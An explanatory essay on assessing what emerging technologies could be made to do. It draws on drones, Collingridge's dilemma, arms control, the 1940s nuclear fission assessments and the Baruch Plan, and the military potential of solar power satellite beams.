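# Assessing emerging technologies by what they could be made to do

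## What could it be made to do? A different question from what will happen

A capability assessment is a study of what people could make a technology do. Physicists made one for nuclear fission in 1940, and in 2026 companies and public institutes make them for AI models before release. Assessors usually start before the technology exists at any scale, and some study machines that nobody can yet build, which is called exploratory engineering. They also consider uses the designers never intended, including hostile ones. Parliaments and regulators have more often asked for a forecast of how society will adopt a technology and what will follow from that. The two kinds of study draw on different evidence, and a reader who confuses them will expect too much of both.

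### Four questions about one drone

People buy small camera drones with four propellers to film weddings. Before any shop sold them, an engineer could have asked four different questions about them.

A camera drone raises four separate questions. The first is whether it could exist at all, and it could if some combination of motors, battery and electronics can lift its own weight. The second is when it would arrive, which depended on the price of batteries and motion sensors, on investors and on luck. The third is what people could make it do. A drone that can lift a one-kilogram camera can lift any other one-kilogram load, and a drone that can hover steadily over a wedding can do the same over a prison yard. The fourth is what people would actually do with it. They have used drones to film weddings, inspect roofs, drop phones to prisoners and fight wars, but nobody could have worked out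 from the drone's design how common each use would be.

What people could make the drone do depends mainly on physics and engineering. Its payload and range follow from weights and energies, and are the same for a photographer and a smuggler. What people will do with it depends mainly on human choices: what they want, what they can afford, what the law forbids and whether anyone enforces it. A consequence forecast is a prediction of what people and institutions will do with a technology and what will follow.

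The war in Ukraine has since partly answered this question. *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security* (Reinhold, 2026) describes Ukrainian and Russian forces using small drones to scout, find targets and strike, and Ukraine using modified commercial technology to attack bombers and airfields deep inside Russia. This is repurposing, which means using a technology, modified or not, outside its intended purpose (the use for which a maker designs and supplies it). An engineer could have calculated years ahead that a hobby drone can carry a small explosive, but not that two armies would soon want such drones in bulk.

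The word "mainly" matters, though. A machine's range is a physical quantity, but it always depends partly on how somebody built or altered the machine.

### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound is a limit that no technology of a given kind can exceed, and a lower bound is a level of performance that at least one workable design could reach. The drone is simple enough to illustrate both.

A craft that hangs in still air from open propellers needs at least this much power:

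P = √(T³ / (2ρA))

Here T is the craft's weight in newtons, ρ is the density of the air and A is the total area that the propellers sweep. The formula comes from the momentum and energy of the air that the propellers must push down, so the limit holds for any blade design and whatever the drone is used for. For a two-kilogram drone with four propellers, each 24 centimetres across, it gives about 130 watts. A battery of 125 watt-hours would run flat in under an hour even with perfect motors and blades, and real ones waste a good share of the power.

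If the owner adds a wing that produces ten times as much lift as drag and flies the machine forward at 15 metres a second, the same weight needs only about 30 watts before losses, and the same battery lasts about four hours. The one-hour limit was correct for hovering craft, but it did not apply to someone who could build a wing from foam board in a weekend.

So an upper bound needs an assumption about who is acting, what they can spend and what they may alter. A limit that follows from the conservation of energy holds under most changes to that assumption, unlike one based on the batteries on sale this year, which may be out of date by next year.

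One working design is enough to establish a lower bound on what a technology could be made to do, and failed attempts don't lower it. Suppose an engineering club flies a home-made drone 20 kilometres with a kilogram on board. The flight shows what a club with that workshop and that much practice can do, but not whether a beginner could manage it alone in a week, which may matter more to a prison governor. Any claim about what could be done depends on the skills, money, time and changes to the machine that it assumes. If an assessor doesn't state these assumptions, readers will have to guess them.

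Lower and upper bounds also support different policy arguments. A believable lower bound is enough to make the case for a precaution, because it means some plausible person could do the harmful thing. Reassurance requires an upper bound that makes generous assumptions about the person. A failed attempt establishes neither bound, since it shows only that one team did not succeed with the effort it made, but it is easy to quote as an upper bound.

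### Technology assessment and Collingridge's dilemma

Technology assessment is the wider practice of studying a technology's effects on people, society and the environment to inform decisions. The best-known body to do this was the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In the 1960s members of Congress complained that they had no scientific advice of their own. Senator Edward Bartlett objected in 1963 that committees often relied on the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Congress created the office in October 1972 to provide "early indications" of technology's probable good and bad effects, whether physical, biological, economic, social or political.

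The founders of the Office of Technology Assessment worried most about secondary consequences, and the office described its task as covering the ways, "expected and unexpected", in which technology affects people's lives. Resources' *The Genie in the Bottle*, an article from the time of the office's creation, said that the intended results of a new device are hard to predict, its direct side effects harder, and its "second- and third-round consequences" harder still. Each stage adds more human decisions to the forecast. For the drone, noise would be a direct side effect. Quarrels between neighbours over cameras above gardens would come in the second round, and the third would include the rules that towns pass to end the quarrels and any businesses those rules force to close.

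The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other products before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics held that it duplicated the work of other bodies and that its reports took too long for the pace of legislation. Congress never repealed the law that created the office. It has since built up a smaller assessment capacity in its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, which published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

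In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in terms that people still cite. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its "harmful social consequences" to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

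Capability assessment solves only part of the knowledge half of Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge was concerned with the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's social consequences, which engineering calculations can't predict. But an assessor can establish early what a technology could be made to do, and sometimes that is enough to act on. If a small group could use a technology to do irreversible harm on a large scale, a government does not need to know how many groups will want to before it starts considering precautions.

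Assessors can learn much more about some technologies than others at an early stage. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson separates the conditions for knowing about a risk from the conditions for controlling it, and uses this distinction to review several decades of environmental and safety regulation. He argues that regulators can foresee a risk, even from a new technology, when it travels through known flows of material or energy. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," he writes. For example, the exhaust from a new kind of engine will consist of gases whose behaviour chemists already know.

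Parson also identifies where early knowledge fails. It can fail because nobody has yet discovered how a technology causes harm. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators, were considered harmless until chemists found in the 1970s that they destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. An assessor in 1960 could have correctly calculated an upper bound on the damage from those gases by every known mechanism, but the bound would have been useless because it left out ozone loss. Early knowledge can also fail when risks depend mostly on how people respond, as with smartphones and adolescent behaviour. Finally, he lists technologies so broad and changeable that a single name covers many different activities, including artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. This is a problem for capability assessment because governments want it most for broad technologies.

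He proposes making room for more speculative inquiry that would "characterize potential risk pathways and bound possibilities", with some discipline about uncertainty. He would also have inquirers ask how people might want to use a capability. This makes human motives relevant again, but it requires less than a forecast. The assessor has to find a use that somebody could plausibly want, but doesn't have to say how common it will become.

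Asking what a technology could be made to do does little to solve the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, the power to act. An early warning comes while few people have money or careers at stake in the technology, but also while the evidence is a calculation and nobody has yet been harmed. Parson accepts that acting at that stage means controlling more than will seem justified in hindsight, under rules that officials can later loosen or tighten.

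Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge instead wanted societies to keep several options open and to prefer technologies with low fixed costs, where people can find mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. He was also suspicious of scientific experts, whom he thought too optimistic, too technical and too close to the large organisations that commission them. The same suspicion applies to capability assessment, which is almost by definition expert work. A partial answer is that a second team with a different funder can check a calculation more easily than a forecast of society. Learning from mistakes also requires that a society can recover from the first one. Where it might not, a bound worked out in advance is worth having even if the experts who produced it were biased.

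### Altmann's four steps, and missile defence

Weapons are the obvious subject for this sort of study. In *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* (March 2026), the physicist and peace researcher Jürgen Altmann sets out a procedure for assessing them. Armed forces have long assessed new technology to fight better, whereas Altmann aims to make war less likely or less destructive. He notes that both kinds of analyst can reach similar technical results.

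The analyst first uses natural science to work out what properties the technology would have, how a weapon's effect would travel, and what it would do to a target. The analyst then turns to military operations and considers the probable uses and targets, the possible collateral damage, and what Altmann calls "unusual modes of use". These include repurposing, which an analyst would miss by considering only the uses the manufacturer describes.

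Assessors next test the technology against fixed criteria. Would it undermine arms-control treaties or break the laws of war? Could it serve in weapons of mass destruction? Could it destabilise a military balance, speed up an arms race or spread to further countries? Would it endanger people, society or the environment? Some of these questions are about capability, such as whether a device could serve in a weapon of mass destruction, but whether it would speed up an arms race requires a consequence forecast because the answer depends on how rival governments react.

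If a technology gets even one bad mark, the analyst moves to the last step and works out options for limits, ways to verify that states comply, and how far the limits must reach into civilian uses. This analysis is for negotiators. A state can license a dangerous technology within its borders and jail offenders, but no authority stands above states, so weapons are limited only when governments agree to limit them.

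Altmann calls the goal preventive arms control, meaning agreed limits on a military technology before armed forces have adopted it. He finds preventive elements in about a dozen treaties, including the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. Some of these treaties forbid development as well as use. But he concludes that these successes did little to slow the general race for better weapons, during the Cold War or after it.

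Altmann's example is defence against ballistic missiles. In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe argued in *Scientific American* that the planned systems could not protect a country from nuclear missiles, and that building them would lead both superpowers to add offensive missiles. The first argument was a capability assessment, and the second was a forecast of consequences based on it. Altmann reports that such arguments played a role in the 1972 treaty that strictly limited US and Soviet missile defences. The negotiators did not stop missiles with multiple warheads, which the physicist Herbert York had described as inseparable from the defences.

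The question arose again in 1983, when President Reagan proposed to make nuclear weapons obsolete with a defence that would include beam weapons in space. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society, the main association of US physicists, found that crucial components would need to improve by several orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand or more). The group also pointed out that weapons in space would threaten satellites, including other space weapons, a capability the technology's sponsors had not advertised.

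The measured shortfall was large enough to rule out a working system soon, but it was not an upper bound on what the technology could do, because later components might close the gap. It was still precise enough to be useful. Altmann counts this study, along with reports from the Office of Technology Assessment and experience within the programme, among the important factors that turned US missile defence away from beam weapons and full national protection in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The Cold War was ending in the same years, so it is hard to say how much the study contributed to the change.

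In 2025 President Trump revived the idea of a missile defense for the whole United States, encouraged by Israel's apparent success against Iranian missiles in 2024. Altmann cites independent experts who estimate that Israel stopped 80 to 85 percent of those missiles, which carried conventional explosives. At the same rate, 15 to 20 of every hundred nuclear warheads would get through. Altmann judges that the basic situation is the same as it was forty or sixty years ago.

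### A neglected subject, and dual use

Missile defence is an exception in the literature. Altmann finds that technology assessment has largely neglected military uses, from textbooks of the 1970s to a 2023 book on technology assessment worldwide. The office that serves the German parliament has published 188 work reports, and he lists five studies on military subjects. In 105 issues of *TATuP*, the German journal of the field, he found five articles that deal directly with military uses. His keyword search may have missed a few, but even ten would be few for that many issues. The US office did better, with a programme on international security that he credits with many highly relevant reports.

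His article belongs to a special issue of *TATuP* on future warfare. Its editors, Weber and Bresinsky, recall in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that their proposal for the issue met with reservations and even dismissal. They reply that several methods of technology assessment, such as scenario techniques, grew out of Cold War thinking about nuclear strategy. They also argue that almost every field of knowledge has a military use, so a scholar who refused everything with one would have to give up science. An assessor can describe what a weapon would do to a densely populated country without helping to build the weapon. The editors had hoped for essays arguing for and against military work by their field, but they received none.

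Reinhold argues from the speed of drone development in Ukraine, where companies and soldiers improve drones in cycles of weeks. Established methods of assessment presuppose time, stability and a clear direction of development. He asks for assessors who examine source code, system architecture and hardware limits and who track capabilities as they change, though he concedes that he has no blueprint for doing this. His objection weakens forecasts of consequences more than it weakens bounds from physics, which stay the same when products change, but it does apply to any estimate based on current components.

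In *Technikfolgenabschätzung in der ,Zeitenwende‘* (roughly, "Technology assessment at the turning point"), Philippi (2026) supports including military technology in technology assessment but warns that assessments can themselves be repurposed. A careful account of what a weapon could do is useful to people who want the weapon as well as those who want to limit it. The American strategist Herman Kahn, for example, studied the effects of nuclear attack and combined the results with a theory of deterrence and escalation that military planners still use.

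The general term for this is dual use. Export-control officials use it narrowly, for items with both civilian and military applications, such as a rocket that can launch a weather satellite or a warhead. The life sciences commonly use it more broadly, for anything with both beneficial and harmful applications, whoever the user is. Research on a pathogen, for example, may lead to a vaccine or help a terrorist. Nearly everything is dual-use in the broad sense, as Weber and Bresinsky's own argument implies, so the label doesn't help an assessor choose what to study first. To choose, the assessor needs to estimate how much harm a technology could be used to do, by whom, and with how much effort.

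Philippi sees the largest change since the nuclear age in the effort required. Enriched uranium is hard to get, while natural pathogens, laboratories and powerful computers are much easier to come by, and engineers now build components in modules that others can combine for new purposes. Software is the easiest to repurpose. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and has no single intended purpose. Its user can switch it from drafting letters to writing software by typing a different request. This makes it difficult to regulate under a law that sorts products by intended purpose, as the first draft of the European Union's AI law did.

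## Nuclear fission, 1940 to 1946

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons (uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei) and detected barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Physicists soon worked out that uranium nuclei had split, which they called fission. Within months they knew that each split released energy and a few more neutrons, which could split other nuclei in a chain reaction. But fission was still a laboratory effect, and most physicists doubted that it could be used to make a bomb, because calculations for ordinary uranium suggested that one would need many tons of metal and explode feebly.

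In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, changed the question by asking what would happen if somebody had a lump of uranium-235 on its own. Ordinary uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of an element with the same chemistry but nuclei of different weights. Less than one percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* points out that nobody had yet isolated even a gram of uranium-235.

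Frisch and Peierls (1940) calculated that about a pound of uranium-235 would be enough for an explosion, and reported this to the British government in a technical paper and a plain-language one. In the plain-language paper, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they estimated that their "super-bomb" would release about as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and that the blast would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city.

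### An estimate more than a hundred times too low

Frisch and Peierls's estimate of one pound (about half a kilogram) was far too low. The MAUD Committee (1941), the group of scientists that the British government set up to examine the idea, urged an early start on the weapon and collaboration with the Americans. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, the committee estimated that a bomb would need ten kilograms, and expected one that existing aircraft could carry in about two years. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium. Frisch and Peierls gave the minimum for an explosion, and a bomb holds more than the minimum, but that difference does not explain how low their estimate was.

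The mistake arose because Frisch and Peierls greatly overestimated how readily neutrons split uranium-235. They had to assume a value because nobody had a pure sample to test.

Their conclusion held because it didn't depend on the exact figure. The British government most needed to know whether an aircraft could carry such a bomb. Bombers of the early 1940s could lift several tons, so the estimate could be more than a hundred times too low without changing the answer. They also underestimated the force of the explosion, which at Hiroshima equalled about 15,000 tons of high explosive.

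Vannevar Bush, who directed US wartime research, then asked for a review of critical mass and destructive power, partly to verify the British results, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) considered the chance of success, the destructive effect and the time needed. It estimated that between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would be required. An aircraft could have carried either amount, though the range was too wide to be of use to an engineer ordering material.

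The error mattered to anyone asking who could build a bomb, and how soon. Separating isotopes was slow and very expensive, and a bomb needed a hundred times more material than estimated, which required factories on a scale that Britain could not manage in wartime. The MAUD Committee had estimated two years, but the work took four, even with American money. A government that used the one-pound estimate to judge which other countries could afford a bomb would have listed many countries, most of which could not.

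### Radiation, shelters and a counter-threat

Although Frisch and Peierls wrote that they did not feel competent to discuss the bomb's strategic value, they went on to discuss it, starting with radiation. They warned that the explosion would leave radioactive substances that would kill anyone who entered the area, even days later, and that the wind could carry enough of them to kill people several miles away. A country could therefore probably not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians. In a passage that the American Nuclear Society quotes, they added that Britain might for this reason be unable to use it. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Seeing a Super-Bomb* (2013) reprints most of their argument.

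The Frisch-Peierls memorandum argued that no material or structure could resist the explosion, and that no shelters would protect people on a large scale. It concluded that if Germany had the bomb, the most effective reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". The memorandum thus described nuclear deterrence five years before anyone had a nuclear weapon.

The physics has held up well, with the qualification that the amount of radioactive dust falling nearby depends on how close to the ground the bomb explodes. The Hiroshima bomb exploded high in the air, and the ruins did not stay deadly for days. In 1954 an American ground-level test on Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, made people ill on an island about a hundred miles away.

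Frisch and Peierls could say much less about what governments would do. They reasoned that Germany might well be developing the weapon, since the theoretical data were all in print. This was sound as a judgment of what German physicists could attempt, but the German army gave up on building a bomb in 1942. The prospect of civilian deaths also did not stop the British government from agreeing, in July 1945, to the bomb's use on Japan.

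The chance that Germany could build an atomic bomb was reason enough to take a precaution, and Britain and the United States chose to build the bomb first.

### Why the board distrusted inspection

By 1946 it was clear that the bomb worked, and the question had become what else a country could do with a nuclear industry. In January the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for talks on atomic energy at the new United Nations. The committee appointed a board of five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. The other members were three industrial executives and Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The board visited the plants, questioned specialists and reported after seven weeks.

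*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) started from the fact that work on atomic energy for peaceful purposes and work on bombs are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Both need uranium mines and refineries. Both can also use enrichment plants, as well as reactors that make plutonium, an artificial element that can fuel either a power station or a weapon. A treaty that allowed all this and banned only the bomb would depend on each country keeping its promise not to build one.

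The board's first idea was to add inspectors. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 of them to check people as well as meters and accounts. Inspectors would also have to track where scientists, and probably students, worked. Able engineers would not want such a job, and the board expected Americans to resent foreign inspectors as much as anybody would. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and its inspectors could not search sensibly for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. National rivalry was the worst problem. If every country ran plants that it could convert to making bombs, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start making them in secret.

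The board proposed changing what counted as a violation. If a treaty allows any country to mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector who finds a mine learns little until someone traces where the ore goes. If only an international body may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The board called such a mine a "red light" and expected it to give early warning, because a country with ore is still a long way from a bomb.

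### Dangerous and safe activities

This approach works only if somebody can list the dangerous activities in advance and the list is short. Barnard and colleagues thought the list was short for physical reasons: uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium became useful only with uranium to start it. They dismissed a prediction, attributed to a high official, that atomic energy would soon come from clay.

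They also judged that nobody would be able to maintain the fusion of light nuclei, the reaction that powers the sun, on Earth in the foreseeable future. The United States set off a fusion explosion only six years later, but a fission bomb was needed to start it, so uranium was still indispensable.

Their geological assumptions were less accurate. They believed that rich ores formed only under very special conditions, so the authorities would have a limited area to watch. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, records that prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946.

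The board called an activity dangerous if it solved one of three problems: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, or making either into a weapon. It included any installation that could solve one after "subtle alterations", whatever the owner intended. Its list of dangerous activities therefore included uranium mining and refining, enrichment, reactors that make plutonium, the plants that extract it, and research on atomic explosives.

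The safe list included radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors and, more doubtfully, large power reactors that burned specially treated fuel. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives a political reason for having such a list. Countries would resent a complete international monopoly and might in time stop supporting it.

An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own and run everything on the dangerous list. It would lease fuel for the safe reactors, and its engineers would visit those reactors to give advice, which would let the engineers see how they were being used without acting as police. The Authority would study atomic explosives itself, so that no country could surprise it with a new method, and it would revise what counted as safe or dangerous as the science changed. It would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country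 seized the plants on its own soil, the others would still have plants on theirs.

The board members knew that the Authority could not prevent a seizure. According to Wu, they expected it would take about a year after a seizure to produce enough bombs to pose a serious threat, and other countries could use that year to respond. The plan's value for security depended heavily on that estimate.

### Could anyone make fuel useless for bombs?

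Power reactors were on the safe list because of denaturing, which means mixing fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) with another isotope of the same element so that it still works in a reactor but not in a bomb. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes again. Barnard and colleagues wrote that denatured uranium-235 and plutonium were unusable for effective explosives "by any methods we now know". They thought a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons, but added that new developments might change this.

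The public heard a stronger promise. On 9 April 1946, twelve days after the report came out, the State Department (1946) issued a clarification by twelve scientists from the bomb project. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, had called them together. They included Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, both members of Lilienthal's board.

The scientists explained that in some cases denaturing would only make a weapon less effective. Building and using a plant to undo it would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had such a plant would need only months. Other governments should not rely on denaturing for even a year's delay unless they could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed. No system of control based on denaturing alone could be safe.

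The scientists weakened the claim and also made the delay from denaturing depend on what other plants a country had, which an outsider might not know. The public had thought the protection came from the fuel alone, which would have made a leased reactor equally safe anywhere.

The idea has worked for uranium, because a weapon cannot be made from uranium that contains too little uranium-235. Anyone who diverts fuel from an ordinary power station has to enrich it further to make a weapon.

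Plutonium that spends a long time in a power reactor accumulates heavier isotopes that make it harder to use in a weapon, and some people in the nuclear industry hoped that this made it harmless. In 1977 the US government disclosed that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. It has not published the exact composition, and some specialists suspect that the material was better suited to weapons than the plutonium in spent fuel from today's power stations. Even so, the US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes could serve in a weapon, and international inspectors do not treat power-reactor plutonium as harmless either.

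The board gave an upper bound on what a country could do with leased fuel, based on the methods that weapon designers knew in 1946. Wu, writing 25 years later, called this bound a technology forecast that nobody had yet demonstrated.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman put Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, in charge of the negotiations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). He had made two important changes to the board's scheme, replacing international ownership of the mines with a looser "dominion" over them and adding punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Lilienthal's board and Acheson's committee had opposed the punishments, apparently because they thought them unworkable.

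Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed first banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing ones, which only the United States had. A system of control would come afterwards.

Wu traces the deadlock to disputes over international ownership, the timing of American disarmament, and the veto. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because foreign managers would interfere in a country's internal affairs. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs gone within three months of an agreement, while Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until others could not arm. Neither government would compromise on the veto. In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American proposals,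 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks went on without result until November 1949.

A better draft probably would not have succeeded. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Americans had sent most of their army home and were coming to rely on the bomb. In July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech, they tested one at Bikini.

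Wu also blames the American faith in technical argument. The commission's scientific committee had found no technical reason to think that effective control was impossible, and when the talks stalled, the majority complained that the Soviet Union was ignoring technical facts. But Stalin had no reason to want a control system, and an analysis of what one had to do couldn't give him one.

Denaturing played almost no part in the failure. Baruch told the commission that the public seemed to have overestimated it, and Wu finds that it never became a major issue. But doubts about the plan's warning time may have had some effect. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, and Wu suggests that such estimates help to explain why Baruch would not let a veto delay punishment.

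A different misjudgement probably did more harm. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, while Bush and the chemist James Conant had said three or four. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Officials who believed the longer estimate had less reason to compromise. Groves's estimate was a guess about another country's skill and effort. An American laboratory later ran a test on that subject, the Nth Country Experiment.

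If the two governments had signed, the mistake about plutonium would have become serious. Countries would have filled large power reactors with denatured plutonium, and everybody would have counted on years of delay that might not have existed.

### India's 1974 test

The world ended up with something close to the arrangement the board had rejected. From the mid-1950s the United States, Canada and others supplied reactors and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully, and an international agency inspected some of the plants. Canada helped India build a research reactor called CIRUS, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised both countries that it would use what they supplied for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked the reactor.

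On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. The reactor needed no conversion, because a reactor that burns natural uranium makes plutonium whatever its purpose, and India had built a plant to extract it. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which engineers in several countries then hoped to use for excavation and mining, and denied that it had broken its promise. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

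The board had feared this kind of repurposing, and its rules would have caught it. The term "research reactor" describes an intended purpose, but the board put such reactors on its safe list only if they were small, used denatured fuel and could not make plutonium in dangerous quantities. CIRUS was large for a research reactor and used natural uranium, so it belonged on the dangerous list, and only the Authority could have run it. An Indian-run CIRUS would therefore have been a violation in 1960, fourteen years before the test. The rule that Canada and India actually agreed on left them arguing about whether an explosion can be peaceful.

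The supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on lists of equipment and materials that its members export only under conditions.

The board was too pessimistic about what governments would do. It thought the chances of safeguarding the future were "hopeless" if nations carried on dangerous activities themselves. Nations have done so ever since. About thirty now run nuclear power stations, and nine have nuclear weapons. Several of the others could build a bomb but have decided not to, for reasons such as alliances, treaties and cost. Nobody could have found those reasons by studying reactors in 1946.

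## Solar power satellites, 1978 to 1981

In the late 1970s, the US government asked how someone might repurpose another civilian energy source, the solar power satellite, which then existed only as drawings. The satellite would collect sunlight in orbit and send the energy to the ground as a microwave beam, and officials wanted to know whether the beam could be used as a weapon.

Peter Glaser proposed solar power satellites in 1968. A satellite in a high orbit is in sunlight about 99 percent of the time, so it could supply electricity day and night, which solar panels on the ground cannot do without storage. The oil embargo of 1973 made energy a national priority, and in 1977 the government's energy and space agencies began a three-year, $15.5 million evaluation.

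The agencies needed something definite to evaluate, so they drew up a reference design. Each satellite would carry about 50 square kilometres of solar cells on a frame 10.4 kilometres long and 5.2 wide. It would be in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same spot. An antenna one kilometre across would radiate 6.85 gigawatts towards a receiver on the ground, about 10 by 12 kilometres, and 5 gigawatts would reach the grid, as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Crews would finish two satellites a year from 2000 until there were 60. Nobody had the rockets or the orbital building yards to do this, so the evaluation was exploratory engineering.

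In *Satellite Power System (SPS) Military Implications* (1978), Claud Bain, an analyst at one of the programme's contractors, expected Americans and foreign governments to ask whether the beams could serve as weapons and how they could be sure nobody would use them that way. In *On the Military Implications of a Satellite Power System* (1980), Vajk, Salkeld and colleagues describe the common fear that a beam straying from its receiver would leave "cooked" people and "scorched" cities. The National Research Council also considered possible military uses in a separate review, *Electric Power From Orbit* (1981).

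### The beam at ground level

A few figures from the design are enough to check that fear. A beam from an antenna of width D spreads at an angle of roughly λ/D, where λ is the wavelength, so a larger antenna or a shorter wave makes a narrower beam. After travelling a distance R, the beam covers an area of about λ²R²/A, where A is the area of the antenna. Dividing the radiated power P by that area gives the greatest intensity on the ground:

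I = PA / (λ²R²)

The reference design transmits 6.85 gigawatts at a wavelength of 12.2 centimetres over a distance of 35,800 kilometres, from an antenna with an area of about 785,000 square metres. The power is therefore spread over about 24 square kilometres, with a peak intensity of about 28 milliwatts per square centimetre. Bain gives 23, mainly because the real antenna would radiate about nine times as strongly at its centre as at its edge. This taper lowers the peak but directs more of the power onto the receiver.

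Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 136 milliwatts per square centimetre, so the strongest part of the beam would be about a sixth as intense, too weak to scorch a city. Living under it might still be harmful. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Solar Power Satellites* (1981), the recommended US limit for workers was 10 milliwatts per square centimetre, less than half the intensity at the centre of the beam, and the Soviet limit was a thousand times stricter. The office thought that researchers knew too little about long exposure to weak microwaves to judge the health risk. Vajk and colleagues wrote that the beam had no known biologically harmful effects, but this is less reassuring if hardly anyone had done the relevant research.

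The formula gives an upper bound of 28 milliwatts for this antenna, power, wavelength and distance. That limit would hold even if an attacker seized the controls and could point the beam anywhere, but not if the attacker could rebuild the satellite.

*SPS Concept Development Reference System Report* traces the 23-milliwatt figure to a worry that a stronger beam would heat the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, and disturb radio communication and navigation. The designers did not choose it with weapons in mind. The threshold was theoretical, and if experiments had shown that the ionosphere could tolerate a stronger beam, engineers would have had a good commercial reason to raise the intensity. That would have unintentionally weakened the reassurance about weapons.

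### A hundred times stronger

Bain also considered a modified satellite with the same antenna but with transmitters that worked at 24.5 gigahertz instead of 2.45. Ten times the frequency means a tenth of the wavelength, and because the formula divides by the square of the wavelength, the intensity on a target would be a hundred times greater. The 23 milliwatts would become 2.3 watts, about 17 times as intense as sunlight, in a spot about one kilometre across instead of ten.

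Bain judged even this weapon only "marginally effective". Each high-frequency transmitter handles less power, so the antenna would need more of them, with more complicated circuits to synchronise them. Its surface would have to be accurate to about a millimetre over a kilometre, whereas the power station could tolerate about a centimetre. Its aim would also have to be ten times more accurate. He thought the cost would probably be prohibitive for what the weapon could do, except that an operating power satellite would already have much of the equipment. That is a large exception, because electricity customers would have paid for the weapon's most expensive parts.

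The weapon's effectiveness would also depend on the target. Bain noted that aircraft were allowed to fly in beams of up to 1.5 watts per square centimetre, and that fast, low-flying ones could shed several times as much heat in the airflow. A beam of 2.3 watts per square centimetre might well be only marginally effective against an aircraft, but it would expose a person standing in the open to 230 times the limit for workers.

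Bain used ten times the frequency as an example, which gives a hundredfold increase in intensity, and added in a footnote that higher frequencies should be practical too. Doubling the frequency again would quadruple the intensity, minus whatever the atmosphere absorbed, so his figure for the modified beam is closer to a lower bound.

Other satellites would be easier targets than anything on the ground because they could come much closer. Within 12,000 kilometres of the antenna, even the unmodified beam would be more intense than sunlight, and Bain thought that within 4,000 kilometres it could overheat and damage a spacecraft that absorbed it well. The huge antenna could probably turn fast enough to follow a satellite on a steady course, but not one dodging at close range.

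The beam could also interfere with radio receivers, which respond to signals far too weak to warm anything. Bain calculated that one power satellite, with its beam spread over a whole hemisphere, would deliver about 0.00005 watts per square metre, which is tolerable for people but significant for many microwave receivers. By adding noise to the beam, its operators could degrade or block selected communications across that hemisphere. This was the use that Bain thought possible without rebuilding the satellite, and an assessor who stopped after comparing the beam with sunlight would have missed it.

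### Military adapters

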